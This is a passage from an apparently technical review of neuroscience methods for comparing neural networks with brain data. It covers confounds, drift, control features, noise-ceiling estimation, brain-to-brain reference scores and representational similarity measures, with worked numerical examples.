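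Changing the stimuli can resolve such cases. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, did this with macaque IT recordings used in Brain-Score. They took 168 pairs of images that showed the same object in the same pose on different backgrounds. They fitted the regression as usual, then tested it by giving the network one image of each pair and predicting the monkeys' responses to the other. In all four networks they tested, the variance explained fell by more than half. The backgrounds were random and don't reveal the object's category, but both IT and the networks respond to them. The regression did predict IT responses, but much of its score reflected something other than object recognition, the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

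### Slow drift in studies of decision-making

Drift can also create false results in studies that don't use a train-test split. Researchers who study decisions often fit a learning model to an animal's choices and then look for neurons that track the model's internal variables. In a common version, each possible action has a value $Q$, which changes whenever the animal takes that action:

$$Q_{t+1}=Q_t+\alpha\,(R_t-Q_t)$$

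Here $R_t$ is the reward on trial $t$ and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With $\alpha=0.1$, a reward of 1 raises a value from 0.50 to 0.55. Many studies reported that 10% to 40% of neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, have activity that varies with one of these action values.

Action values and firing rates both change slowly, so they can appear correlated even when they are unrelated. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, independently of the task. The standard test classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, when chance should give about 10%. It also detected 42% of simulated neurons that did encode an action value. When they compared real recordings with action values from unrelated simulations, the test classified 36% of neurons in a monkey's motor cortex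 and 23% in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as action-value neurons.

The test goes wrong because it treats every trial as independent evidence, although successive trials in a drifting signal largely repeat one another. Longer experiments are expected to raise the share of false positives among randomly drifting neurons, because the threshold for significance falls as the number of trials grows.

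Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed comparing each neuron's activity with action values from other sessions as well as its own. A real action-value neuron should follow the values from its own session more closely. In simulations, this test detected 29% of the real action-value neurons and reduced false positives to chance level. When they applied it to earlier recordings from the rat basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%.

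Shin, Jang and colleagues replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021) with recordings from several brain areas in rats and monkeys. When they simulated drift as strong as in their rat data, the standard test flagged just over 10% of neurons instead of the expected 5%, a bias far smaller than in the earlier simulations. They then reanalysed the rat recordings with several stricter tests, including one that randomised the timing of each neuron's fluctuations while preserving how slowly they changed. Signals related to action value remained significant in most areas they examined, including parts of the striatum.

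Shin and colleagues also argued that borrowing values from other sessions can be too strict. In their task, the better option switched sides at the start of each block, and blocks were each about 40 trials long, so the action values from different sessions rose and fell almost in step, or in exact opposition. A neuron that encodes action value will therefore also correlate with values from the wrong session, and fail the test. A control is informative only if it removes the signal of interest along with the claimed link to the stimulus or task.

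### A checklist of controls

The same applies to control features in a network study. Each control preserves some properties of the model features and destroys others, so when a control performs as well as the model features, the interpretation depends on which properties it preserved.

| Control | What it preserves | What a tie with the model suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Simple stimulus features, such as word rate, position or image contrast | Only the properties listed | The score may need nothing more complex |
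| Untrained copy of the network | Architecture, along with signals such as position and length | Training did not improve the prediction |
| Random features of the same number | Size of the feature table | The score comes from the regression's flexibility |
| Random features with matched autocorrelation | Size and slow change over time | Similarity between neighbouring samples is enough |
| Time-shifted model features | The model's own values, attached to the wrong moments | The match with particular stimuli doesn't matter |
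| Model features computed with earlier sentences removed | Trained features of the current sentence | Wider context adds nothing |

Hadidi and colleagues averaged the untrained network over five sets of random weights, because the best layer varied from one set to another. An untrained network is a weak baseline on its own. Beating it shows that training helped, but the improvement could come entirely from better encoding of simple features, such as how common a word is. Including those features directly in a joint regression is a better control.

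A time shift usually moves the whole feature table along by some number of samples and wraps the end round to the start. Researchers can repeat this with many shifts to find out what scores arise by chance. The shift needs to be long enough to break up the autocorrelation, and it must not match a regular pattern in the experiment. In the larger of the two passage experiments, every passage has four sentences, so shifting the features by four sentences would leave the position signal intact and the control would score too well.

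### What a very strict rule can show

Jia combines most of these controls into one demanding test. For the prediction claim, a model has to beat both the nuisance features and the best of eight "severe" controls, which include random features, time-shifted features, shuffled word order and features from the wrong layer. None of Jia's 146 final comparisons passed, and Jia classified all of them as explained by the controls.

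Passing such a test would be strong evidence, but failing it is harder to interpret, partly because picking the best of eight controls by score favours the controls, just as picking the best layer on the test data favours the model. If all eight controls predict equally well and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, a model that is truly better by 0.014 would on average only match the best control's score.

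The controls also rule out different explanations. Features with the word order shuffled still contain the words, and features from a different layer still come from the trained model. If the wrong layer predicts the data equally well, that suggests the choice of layer doesn't matter. This casts doubt on claims about matching stages of processing, but not on whether the model predicts the brain. Jia acknowledges that severe controls can absorb variance that overlaps with real language processing.

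The larger problem is that the models had little advantage over the controls to explain. Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, applied a less demanding rule to the same three main datasets, and 67 of 432 comparisons (about 16%) passed. If a model and eight equally good controls differed only by chance, the model would come first about 11% of the time. The models' average scores across participants were still below the best control's on every dataset.

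In Jia's study, 5,541 of 11,232 raw scores (49%) were above zero, about what we would expect if the scores were scattered around zero. Jia nevertheless describes positive predictions as widespread. The average correlations per participant were 0.006, 0.000 and 0.003, with uncertainty intervals that all included zero. Because the models barely predicted the recordings, we can't infer much from their losing to a control about whether a confound produced the scores in other studies. The result may reflect weak models, noisy data or an analysis that misses real effects.

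Jia tested the last possibility by adding artificial signals to simulated data, and the analysis recovered a strong one. When the signal strength was varied, the analysis detected signals above a certain strength in at least 80% of runs. But Jia cautions that this strength cannot be translated into the size of a real brain effect, so the simulation does not show that the test could detect a language model that predicts the brain as well as researchers might realistically hope. A better check would be to apply the same rule to a dataset where the model has already kept a clear advantage after researchers used contiguous splits and accounted for nuisance features.

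## Setting the ceiling: noise in the recordings and differences between brains

Suppose a model has passed the controls and predicts a voxel's responses to new stories with a correlation of 0.5. That score could be close to the best possible or far from it, depending on how much the voxel's responses would vary if the person heard the same stories again. A model that receives only the stimulus cannot predict this variation. The noise ceiling is the best score such a model could reach on a given set of recordings. Researchers also use the brain-to-brain score, which measures how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. The two are easy to confuse, but a model can score well below the noise ceiling and still exceed the brain-to-brain score.

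### Deriving the noise ceiling

Researchers often present each stimulus $m$ times and average the responses. The average for stimulus $i$ is

$$y_i=s_i+e_i$$

where $s_i$ is the signal, the part of the response that recurs every time, and $e_i$ is the noise that remains after averaging. Let the signal have variance $\sigma_s^2$ across stimuli and the noise in a single presentation have variance $\sigma_n^2$. If the noise is independent from one presentation to the next, the average has noise variance $\sigma_n^2/m$.

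The best possible model predicts $s_i$ exactly. The noise is unrelated to the signal, so the covariance between this model's predictions and the recorded averages is $\sigma_s^2$, and their correlation is

$$\eta=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s\sqrt{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_n^2/m}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_n^2/m}}$$

*Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) proves that no other function of the stimulus can do better. The fraction under the root is the reliability, $\rho$, the share of the variance in the averaged responses that is signal. The reliability is therefore the ceiling on explained variance, and its square root is the ceiling on correlation.

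Nobody can observe the signal directly, so researchers estimate the reliability from the repeats. They split the presentations of each stimulus into two random halves, average each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across stimuli. The halves share the signal, but each averages only $m/2$ presentations and so has noise variance $2\sigma_n^2/m$. Their correlation is

$$r_{\text{half}}=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+2\sigma_n^2/m}$$

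This is lower than the reliability of the full average. Solving for the noise and substituting it into the formula for $\rho$ gives the Spearman-Brown correction, named after two psychologists who worked on mental tests in 1910:

$$\rho=\frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1+r_{\text{half}}},\qquad \eta=\sqrt{\rho}$$

If the two halves correlate at 0.5, the reliability is 1/1.5, or 0.67, and the ceiling on the correlation is 0.82. The model with a correlation of 0.5 has reached 0.61 of that ceiling. It explains 25% of the variance out of a possible 67%, which is 37.5% of the explainable variance, or 0.61 squared.

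A common mistake is to skip the square root and divide 0.5 by 0.67, which puts the model at 0.75 of the ceiling. Van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart (2025), in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, warn that split-half reliability is a limit on explained variance, but is easily mistaken for a limit on correlation because it is itself computed as a correlation. Their literature analysis suggests that most papers using this kind of ceiling make the mistake. The square root is needed because both halves of the data contain noise, whereas a model's prediction contains none of the recording's noise. Someone who also forgot the Spearman-Brown correction would divide 0.5 by 0.5 and conclude that the model had reached the ceiling.

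Scores expressed as variance need no square root. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Yaghoobzadeh and Daliri (2025) start from a ceiling on correlation, so they square it before dividing a model's unique variance by it.

The ceiling is a property of the dataset rather than the brain area. If the researchers in the example doubled the number of presentations, the reliability would rise from 0.67 to 0.80 and the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.89. Raw scores from datasets with different numbers of repeats are therefore not comparable. The estimate also needs a lot of data and works poorly when the two halves barely correlate. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* describes a laboratory that typically used it with hundreds of images and about 50 repeats of each.

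Behavioural data also have a ceiling. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) computes one for people's ratings of images, then lowers it to account for disagreement among ten separately trained copies of a network. This adjusted ceiling is appropriate for judging a type of network but too lenient for judging a single copy, whose predictions are fixed.

### Five ways to estimate the ceiling

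Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, worked out mathematically what five common methods measure. Two estimate the ceiling for averaged responses, which suits experiments that show one person the same stimuli many times. The other three estimate the ceiling for a single recording, which suits experiments in which many people each hear a story or watch a film once and researchers fit the model to each person separately. More repeats raise the ceiling for averaged responses towards 1 but don't change the ceiling for a single recording.

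| Method | What it computes | Ceiling for | If the signal differs between recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half | Correlation between two half-averages, corrected as above | Average | Too low, but less so with more recordings |
| Across-trial variance | Share of the average's variance left after subtracting the noise, estimated from how much the repeats disagree | Average | Too low, but less so with more recordings |
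| Leave-one-out correlation | Correlation of one recording with the average of the others | Single recording | Too low, however many recordings there are |
| Trial-to-mean correlation | Correlation of one recording with the average of all, including itself | Single recording | Too low once there are enough recordings |
| Leave-one-out prediction | Accuracy of a regression that predicts one recording from all units in the others | Single recording | Usually too low, because data are limited |

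The last column matters because the usual derivation assumes every recording contains the same signal. This is roughly true when one person sees the same images again, but not when the recordings come from different people, whose brains differ in anatomy and organisation. Maier and colleagues therefore treat the signal as a mixture of underlying response patterns, with weights that can change from one recording to the next.

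#### Averaged responses

Suppose four people watch the same film. The signal in their average has variance 1, their individual signals vary around it with variance 0.5, and each recording has noise with variance 2. The true ceiling for the average is $\sqrt{1/(1+2/4)}$, or 0.82. The across-trial variance method gives 0.75, because it counts the differences between people as noise. With 16 people, the true ceiling is 0.94 and the estimate is 0.93. The split-half method has almost the same bias.

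Both methods can also overestimate reliability. If a voxel has almost no signal, sampling error makes some estimates of its reliability negative. Researchers set these to zero but keep the estimates that are too high by chance, which raises the average. Maier and colleagues found this bias in voxels with weak signal when there were few stimuli or few repeats.

#### Single recordings

When the signal is the same in every recording, leave-one-out correlation underestimates the ceiling because the average of the other recordings still contains noise. Trial-to-mean correlation usually overestimates it because the average includes the recording's own noise. With equal signal and noise variance and four recordings, the true ceiling is 0.71, while leave-one-out correlation gives 0.61 and trial-to-mean correlation gives 0.79. Both estimates approach the true ceiling as the number of recordings grows.

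If people differ, the two methods converge on the wrong value. For example, a voxel might respond only to faces in one person, while the voxel in the same place responds equally to faces and scenes in the average person. If faces and scenes occur independently, the average correlates with this person's signal at only 0.71. With a true ceiling of 0.80, both methods then approach 0.57. An encoding model fitted to this person could reach 0.80, which is 141% of the estimated ceiling. Trial-to-mean correlation is therefore not a safe upper bound when the recordings come from different people.

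The bias does not arise when a model makes the same prediction for everyone, as in RSA, which compares how two systems arrange the same stimuli. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) describes the usual RSA ceiling. Researchers correlate each person's table of dissimilarities with the group average twice. Including that person in the average gives an upper bound, and leaving them out gives a lower bound.

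Leave-one-out prediction, which Schrimpf and colleagues introduced for language models, predicts each person's responses with a regression from everyone else's units, which avoids the problem of mismatched voxels. With enough people and long enough recordings, it could reach the true ceiling even when brains differ. But the number of predictors grows with every person added. In one of Maier and colleagues' datasets, 16 people watched the same television episode. Predicting one viewer from the 327 IT voxels of each of the other 15 gives 4,905 predictors for 1,976 time points, so the regression overfits.

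Researchers then extrapolate to an infinite number of people by fitting the curve $v_0(1-e^{-n/\tau_0})$ to the scores obtained with $n$ people. Maier and colleagues argue that this underestimates the ceiling because the curve levels off too soon and ignores overfitting. *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing* (2026) applies the method to four people watching films, so it fits a curve with two free parameters to at most three group sizes. Its highest correlation is about 0.4, which it interprets as a sign of low noise and little variation between people. But a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to 16% of the variance, so the recordings may be noisy, the people may differ, or the method may have underestimated the ceiling.

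#### Simulations and real recordings

Maier and colleagues tested their formulas on simulated recordings from a grid of 100 voxels, where they knew the true ceiling. They generated signals, mixed them with different weights in each voxel and added noise. To imitate different people, they changed where on the grid each signal was strongest.

When the signal stayed the same, both methods for averages matched the true ceiling, apart from the bias in weak voxels. The leave-one-out correlation approached the ceiling from below, and the trial-to-mean correlation approached it from above. When the signal differed, all the methods ended up underestimating the ceiling. Trial-to-mean correlation fell below it at about eight recordings, and leave-one-out prediction levelled off far below it.

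They then ran the methods on three real datasets. The first had 12 fMRI repeats of 100 images from one person. The second had 80 repeats of 200 images from one person, recorded with scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG). The third was the television dataset. The estimates changed with the number of recordings much as the formulas predicted. This is a limited check because nobody knows the true ceiling for real data, and many simulated settings with different true ceilings reproduced the same curves. The true ceiling for the average could lie anywhere between the across-trial variance estimate and 1.

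All five methods also assume that the noise in different recordings is independent. If repeats in the same scanning run share a slow drift, the methods wrongly treat the drift as signal and the ceiling comes out too high. Changes in heart rate or gaze that the stimulus reliably causes count as signal, because a model could in principle predict them from the stimulus.

#### Recommendations

For averaged responses, Maier and colleagues recommend the across-trial variance method and advise treating the result as a lower bound if the recordings may contain different signals. Signals can differ even between recordings from one person, for example because an image looks familiar the second time. For single recordings with the same signal, they recommend leave-one-out correlation as the lower bound and trial-to-mean correlation as the upper bound, provided the recording isn't much less noisy than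 the rest. If the recordings come from different people, only a lower bound is available. For each unit, they suggest using separate validation data to choose the highest of several leave-one-out estimates.

If researchers know only a lower bound on the ceiling, they should report a range. A model with a raw correlation of 0.30 and a ceiling of at least 0.40 has reached between 30% and 75% of the true ceiling. Reporting only 75% would present the most favourable case as the result.

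### How a low ceiling makes a model look finished

If the estimated ceiling is 0.5, a correlation of 0.45 gives a score of 90%, and readers would reasonably conclude that little is left to explain. If the true ceiling is 0.8, the model has reached only 56% of it, or 32% in terms of variance. Schrimpf and colleagues found that GPT2-xl came close to 100% of the ceiling on two language datasets, but they estimated that ceiling using leave-one-out prediction with extrapolation. The ceiling was therefore probably too low, in addition to the problems with how they split the data. Maier and colleagues suggest that this bias may explain why language models so often score above ceilings estimated this way.

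A single voxel can score above 100% by chance, so one such score doesn't prove that the ceiling is wrong. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) describe this chance effect in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, where they estimated the ceiling from ten repeats of a test story. An average above 100% across many voxels is harder to explain by chance.

Dividing by the ceiling can also change which model scores higher, because averaging the ratios gives more weight to noisy units. Suppose two voxels have ceilings of 0.2 and 0.8. Model A reaches correlations of 0.10 and 0.60, and model B reaches 0.16 and 0.40. A has the higher raw average (0.35 against 0.28), but B has the higher average after normalisation (0.65 against 0.625). B ranks higher only because of its score on the noisier voxel, whose ceiling is also harder to estimate. Raw scores are therefore worth reporting as well.

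Comparisons between brain areas can also be misleading. Brains usually differ more in language areas than in early sensory ones, so methods that estimate the ceiling by comparing people will tend to underestimate it more in language areas. A model could then seem to explain those areas better than it does.

### Other brains as the reference

Even an accurate noise ceiling may be the wrong target for a model of brains in general. Part of each person's repeatable response is specific to that person, and we shouldn't expect a general model to reproduce it.

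In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues propose that a model's internal activity should differ from a brain's no more than one brain's differs from another's. The name refers to Alan Turing's test of whether people can tell a machine's conversation from a human's. Their version keeps the requirement of human-like behaviour and adds the comparison of internal activity.

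The researcher first chooses a measure of similarity, such as linear regression with a correlation score, then applies it to every pair of animals and to the model paired with each animal. The model passes if a statistical test detects no difference between the two sets of scores and the model's scores are not systematically worse.

This rule is weak because a test with few animals and noisy data often misses a real difference. The pairs are also not independent, because each subject appears in several of them. For example, 50 pairs can come from only ten people. An estimate of the gap between model and brain, with its uncertainty, would be more informative than a pass.

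#### Correcting for noise in both brains

When one brain predicts another, both sides are noisy. To correct for this, Feather and colleagues split each animal's trials into halves and compute

$$\frac{\operatorname{corr}(\hat b_1,\,b_2)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{corr}(\hat b_1,\hat b_2)\;\operatorname{corr}(b_1,b_2)}}$$

Here $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the target animal's responses in the two halves, and $\hat b_1$ and $\hat b_2$ are the predictions of those responses from the other animal's, each fitted and computed on its own half. If the numerator is 0.4, the correlation between the two predictions is 0.8, and the correlation between the target's halves is 0.5, then the corrected score is 0.63. The same formula applies to a model, with its activations in place of the other animal's responses.

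The paper also applies the Spearman-Brown correction to both terms in the denominator. But the numerator still comes from half the trials, so the corrected scores are too low. In the example, this lowers 0.63 to 0.52. The error affects the scores of both models and brains, though not necessarily by the same amount. The derivation is also approximate, because it treats noise in the predicting animal as if it only added random error to the predictions, when in a regression it also distorts the weights.

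#### Below, at or above the brain-to-brain score

The brain-to-brain score is usually lower than the noise ceiling. Suppose that, after noise correction, a perfect model would score 1, another monkey's IT scores 0.70, and a network scores 0.63. The network's score is 63% of the noise ceiling but 90% of the brain-to-brain score. On several standard vision benchmarks, networks are now similarly close to the brain-to-brain score, and Feather and colleagues conclude that the field needs new benchmarks more than small gains on the old ones.

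A model that falls below the brain-to-brain score lacks something brains share, at least in a form the chosen mapping can use. If it reaches the score, that dataset and measure can't distinguish it from another brain, but a harder dataset might. Feather and colleagues treat a pass as a reason to test the model again with new stimuli and other measures.

A model can exceed the brain-to-brain score if it represents what people have in common and leaves out their peculiarities. The average of many people's guesses is often closer to the truth than most individual guesses, and a network trained on very varied data might likewise resemble an average brain. A model can also exceed the score because the recordings are poor. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that a finite dataset gives only a lower bound on how alike two brains are. In mouse visual cortex, one extrapolation suggested that the score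 would approach 1.0 as researchers recorded more neurons. In that case, the score would reach the noise ceiling, and most of the apparent difference between the animals would come from sampling too few cells.

Malhotra and Bowers found that swapping the background of an image removed more than half of a network's score on IT. Feather and colleagues reply that IT itself encodes properties unrelated to an object's category, so a good model of IT should respond to backgrounds too. Repeating the swap with the reference, in which one monkey's IT predicts another's, would test this directly. If the reference score fell just as much, the network's loss would reflect how IT works rather than a flaw in the network.

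### Pairs of people, group averages and the number of features

The brain-to-brain score depends on whether researchers predict a person's responses from another individual's or from a group average. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared both using fMRI recordings of ten people who watched about 1,100 three-second videos. For the lower estimate, they predicted each person's responses from those of five others, one at a time. For the upper estimate, they predicted each person's responses from the average of the other nine. The second estimate was substantially higher, largely because averaging removes noise.

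With ridge regression, the best of their 47 models matched or beat the lower estimate in almost all the visual areas they examined. Höfling and colleagues doubt that this means much, because a large share of the variance remained unexplained. They suggest that the group average may be a more meaningful target. But the average is not a strict upper limit, because averaging also blurs responses that fall in slightly different places in different people. When recordings have few neurons per animal, Feather and colleagues instead pool the neurons of all the other animals, which keeps each neuron's response separate but adds predictors.

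A network may also predict a person's brain responses better than another person's brain does simply because it gives the regression more predictors and less noisy ones. Höfling and colleagues gave the regression 5,919 features per model, but measurements from only one area of the predicting brain. Their surface map has about 32,000 points per hemisphere, which their atlas divides into 180 areas, so a typical area has fewer than 200 points per hemisphere, although V1 has many more. The network's features also contain no measurement noise, whereas the predicting person's responses to the training videos were averages of only three presentations.

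Suppose a target area's responses depend equally on ten independent signals that every brain contains. If the electrodes in a second animal pick up only five of them, those recordings explain 50% of the variance in the target area. A network that represents seven of the ten, along with thousands of irrelevant features, explains up to 70%. The network can therefore predict the responses better than the second animal's recordings do, even though it lacks three of the signals.

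*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) offers some evidence against the objection. After reducing every network's activations to 1,000 components, it found no relationship between a layer's number of features and its score in IT. In V4, having more than 1,000 features helped slightly. But this compares networks with one another, so it is little evidence about how a network with thousands of features compares with a brain with a hundred recorded neurons. A fairer comparison would give the network only as many features as the recording has units, or measure how the brain-to-brain score grows as units are added. Mapping in both directions, as Thobani and colleagues do with inter-animal transforms, also penalises irrelevant features. In Höfling and colleagues' data, models did not reach the reference under RSA, which fits no weights. We would expect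 this if the regression's flexibility helped the networks, though RSA differs from regression in other ways too.

Finally, two sources with the same score may predict different parts of a person's brain responses. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, used repeated fMRI responses to 515 photographs to find the patterns across voxels that reliably recurred in each person's early and intermediate visual areas. Three patterns carried 88.6% of the total weight on average. The team then measured how much of each pattern could be recovered from another source, either other people's brains or a neural network. Other people's brains recovered 96% of the leading pattern and, in a weighted average, 87% of the first ten. In some cases, a trained and an untrained network predicted a person's responses about equally well but recovered different patterns. Comparing how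 much of each pattern a network and other brains recover can therefore reveal a mismatch that a single brain-to-brain score misses.

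## Comparing the arrangement of stimuli instead of fitting a mapping

A network can do well in a regression simply because it offers many noise-free predictors. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) removes that advantage because it fits no weights. Researchers measure how much the brain's responses differ for every pair of stimuli, do the same for the network's activations, and check whether the two sets of differences agree. They don't have to pair up individual units, voxels or neurons, so they can compare a layer of 10,000 units with a patch of 200 voxels, or a monkey's neurons with a person's fMRI data.

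The method is this general because it discards a lot of information. In *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) first discard the location of each neuron, then each neuron's own response profile. This leaves the representational geometry, which is the set of distances between the responses to different stimuli. Rotating all the responses or shifting them all by the same amount doesn't change it. The geometry still determines how well a decoder could recover any property of the stimuli, provided the noise has a known distribution and is equally strong in every direction and for every stimulus.

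### From responses to a score

For each stimulus $i$, let $u_i$ be the list of responses across all channels. The simplest dissimilarity between two stimuli is the squared distance

$$d_{ij}=\sum_p (u_{ip}-u_{jp})^2$$

Some researchers measure the dissimilarity between two stimuli as one minus the correlation between their lists of responses, which ignores differences in the overall level of activity. With $K$ stimuli there are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, and their dissimilarities fill a table, usually called a representational dissimilarity matrix. The researcher builds one table for the brain area and one for each network layer, then scores each layer by correlating the entries of its table with those of the brain area's table.

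Suppose the stimuli are a red circle, a red square, a green circle and a green square. One unit in the model responds +2 to squares and −2 to circles, and another responds +1 to red and −1 to green. The brain area also has one neuron for each property, but its shape neuron responds ±1 and its colour neuron responds ±2.

| The two stimuli differ in | Pairs | Squared distance in the model | Squared distance in the brain |
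|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Colour only | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Both | 2 | 20 | 20 |

Across the six pairs, the tables correlate at −0.04, so RSA shows no resemblance. But halving the output of the model's shape unit and doubling that of its colour unit reproduces both neurons' responses exactly, so a linear regression gives a perfect score.

Whether regression or RSA gives the right result depends on whether the scale of each property is meaningful. If every channel has noise with a standard deviation of 1, squares and circles lie 4 standard deviations apart in the model and only 2 in the brain. A downstream neuron could then tell shapes apart more reliably from the model's activity than from the brain's, and the reverse holds for colour. In that case the difference is real and regression hides it. But if the brain's colour channel has large values only because of where the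 electrode was placed, the difference comes from the measurement, and RSA gives the model a lower score because of it.

Standardising every channel beforehand raises the correlation to 1 here, but only because each channel carries a single property. If the model's two units each carried a mixture of properties, as they would after a 45-degree rotation, they would already have equal variance, and standardising both systems would give a correlation of 0.69.

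The measure used to compare the tables also matters. In this example, a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, gives 0.50, and the cosine similarity, which doesn't subtract the mean distance, gives 0.79.

### Centred kernel alignment and Procrustes distance

Machine-learning researchers more often use centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the responses of the two systems, with one row per stimulus and the mean of each column subtracted. The usual linear version is

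$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\;\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The matrix $XX^\top$ is a table of similarities between stimuli, so CKA also compares two tables. Alex Williams, writing in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, notes that RSA and CKA are formally equivalent once RSA includes a step that centres its table. In the example, CKA is 128/272, or 0.47.

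Procrustes distance compares the responses themselves after finding the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings them closest together. The angular version is

$$\theta(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\;\arccos\frac{\langle X,\,YQ\rangle}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\langle X,YQ\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds the products. Researchers often rescale the angle to a score, $1-2\theta/\pi$, so that 1 is a perfect match. In the example no rotation helps, the fraction is 16/20, and the score is 0.59. The angle is also a proper distance, or shape metric: it is symmetric, and two systems that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. This lets researchers place many brains and networks on one map and cluster them.

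| Measure | Changes that don't affect it | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with no penalty | Any invertible linear map of the model | 1 |
| Soft matching | Reordering the units or rescaling any one of them | 1 |
| RSA with Pearson correlation | Rotation, shift, one overall scale | −0.04 |
| RSA with rank correlation | The same, plus any change that keeps the distances in order | 0.50 |
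| Linear CKA | Rotation, shift, one overall scale | 0.47 |
| Angular Procrustes | Rotation, shift, one overall scale | 0.59 |

These measures can't be ranked from strictest to most lenient, because soft matching is stricter than RSA about which unit does what but more lenient about how strongly each unit responds. The last two measures are unaffected by the same changes but give different scores because they penalise other changes by different amounts.

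### Noise and small stimulus sets

Noise makes stimuli look further apart than they are. If each of $P$ channels has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the measured squared distance between two stimuli is too large by $2P\sigma^2$ on average. With 100 channels and a noise variance of 0.1, two stimuli with identical true responses have an average measured squared distance of 20, as large as that of the most distant pairs in the example.

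Adding the same amount to every distance doesn't change a Pearson correlation, but noise rarely adds the same amount to every pair. A stimulus with fewer repeats has a noisier average, so all its distances rise more. Slow drift makes stimuli that appear close together in time look more alike than they are, because they share the drift.

The standard remedy is to estimate each distance from two independent parts of the data:

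$$\hat d_{ij}=\big(\hat u_i^{(1)}-\hat u_j^{(1)}\big)^{\!\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(\hat u_i^{(2)}-\hat u_j^{(2)}\big)$$

The superscripts mark the two parts, and $\Sigma$ describes how noisy the channels are and how their noise is correlated. Noise in one part is unrelated to noise in the other, so it averages out. When two stimuli produce the same true responses, the estimates scatter around zero and about half of them are negative. The parts should come from separate scanning runs, since otherwise the same drift enters both. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) used this estimator on recordings from six areas of mouse visual cortex. Dividing each cell's response by its noise level made the areas clearly easier to tell apart, but correcting for noise correlations between cells as well added little.

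CKA has a related bias because the diagonal of $XX^\top$ holds each stimulus's similarity to itself, which is large and positive whatever the system computes. For two tables of random numbers with $n$ stimuli and $p$ features each, CKA is about $p/(p+n)$. That is 0.01 with 10,000 stimuli and 100 features, but 0.99 with 100 stimuli and 10,000 features. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that brain data typically resemble the second case, because experiments have few stimuli and many channels. A corrected version leaves out the diagonal, so unrelated data score around zero. A high CKA score between a network and a brain area means very little unless the paper states which version it used.

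### Generalising to new people and new stimuli

To compare two models, many researchers compute the difference between the models' RSA scores for each person and run a t-test across people. This accounts for differences between people but treats the stimuli as fixed, although researchers usually want to draw conclusions about images in general, not just the 60 they showed.

Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that were equally good over 1,000 stimuli, then drew a smaller set of stimuli for each simulated experiment. Methods that accounted only for variation between people found a significant difference in up to 60% of experiments with 40 people, when the rate should have been 5%. In any small set of stimuli, one model does better by chance. Testing more people measures that difference more precisely, so false positives become more common.

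The remedy is to resample the stimuli as well. A bootstrap draws stimuli at random from the experiment, with repeats allowed, rebuilds the tables (leaving out pairs of a stimulus with itself) and recomputes the scores. The spread of the scores shows how much they depend on the choice of stimuli. Resampling people and stimuli together overstates the uncertainty, because it counts measurement noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct for this by combining three bootstraps:

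$$\hat\sigma^2=2\big(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{people}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{stimuli}}\big)-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

Suppose people contribute a variance of 1, stimuli 4 and noise 1, for a true total of 6. Resampling only people gives 2, resampling only stimuli gives 5, and resampling both gives 8. The formula gives 2 × (2 + 5) − 8 = 6. In simulations, the estimates were accurate with at least 20 people and 40 stimuli, which many experiments don't have.

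Even a valid test provides little evidence for a model if it only checks whether the model's match to the data is above zero. Physically similar stimuli tend to produce similar responses in almost any system, so Schütt and colleagues expect most models to pass.

### When the stimuli create the match

Two systems can arrange stimuli alike while responding to different properties of them. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls this a mimic effect. For example, if the glossy objects in a set are also the round ones, a system that responds only to gloss and one that responds only to shape will arrange the set similarly.

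One test of this used images that macaques had seen while electrodes recorded from IT. The researchers added a small patch to each image, with a different position for each category, and put the patches close together for categories with similar IT responses. A convolutional network trained on these images learned to use only the patch, and its accuracy was around chance on images without the patch. Yet its table matched the macaque table as well as the table of a network trained normally on photographs did. When the patch positions were unrelated to the IT distances, the score was significantly lower.

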